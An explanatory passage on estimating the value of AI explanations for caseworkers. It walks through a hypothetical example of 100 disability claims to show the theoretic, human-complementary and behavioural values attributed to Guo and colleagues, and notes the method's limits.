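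Before paying for any of these designs, an agency can estimate whether there is much to gain. Guo and colleagues begin with an ideal reader who extracts everything relevant from the available information. An explanation adds nothing for this reader, because the software computes it from the same information and the AI's answer. It can help real people only by helping them use information they already have but would otherwise miss. (A retrieved document that the user did not have before is different, because it adds information.)

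Suppose an agency has 100 disability claims for which it knows the right decision, and counts how many each approach gets right.

| Approach | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always grant, without reading any file | 60 |
| Caseworkers with an AI recommendation | 88 |
| Caseworkers with a recommendation and an explanation | 90 |
| Ideal reader of the whole file | 95 |

Guo and colleagues would calculate three values from these figures:

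1. The theoretic value is 95 − 60 = 35. This is the most that anyone could gain from the information in the files.
2. The human-complementary value is 95 − 88 = 7. This is what caseworkers still miss, provided that nobody could do better by reversing some of their decisions.
3. The behavioural value is 90 − 88 = 2. This is what the explanation actually added in a trial.

Two points out of a possible seven is a modest success, and a better display might gain some of the other five. If caseworkers had already been right 94 times, an explanation could have added at most one point, and the agency could have saved the cost of the trial. Guo and colleagues re-analysed the product review experiment and found a similar problem. The explanations contained almost nothing useful that people had not already worked out, so their failure was predictable.

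The ideal reader's performance is hard to estimate. Guo and colleagues group similar cases, calculate the best decision for each group, and test those decisions on cases they had set aside. Without this test, the method can fit individual files too closely and make the ideal reader look perfect. The calculation also requires a known right answer for every case, which an agency may never have for asylum claims. When the task is to forecast an outcome such as reoffending, even the ideal reader will often be wrong, so even the best explanation may add little.
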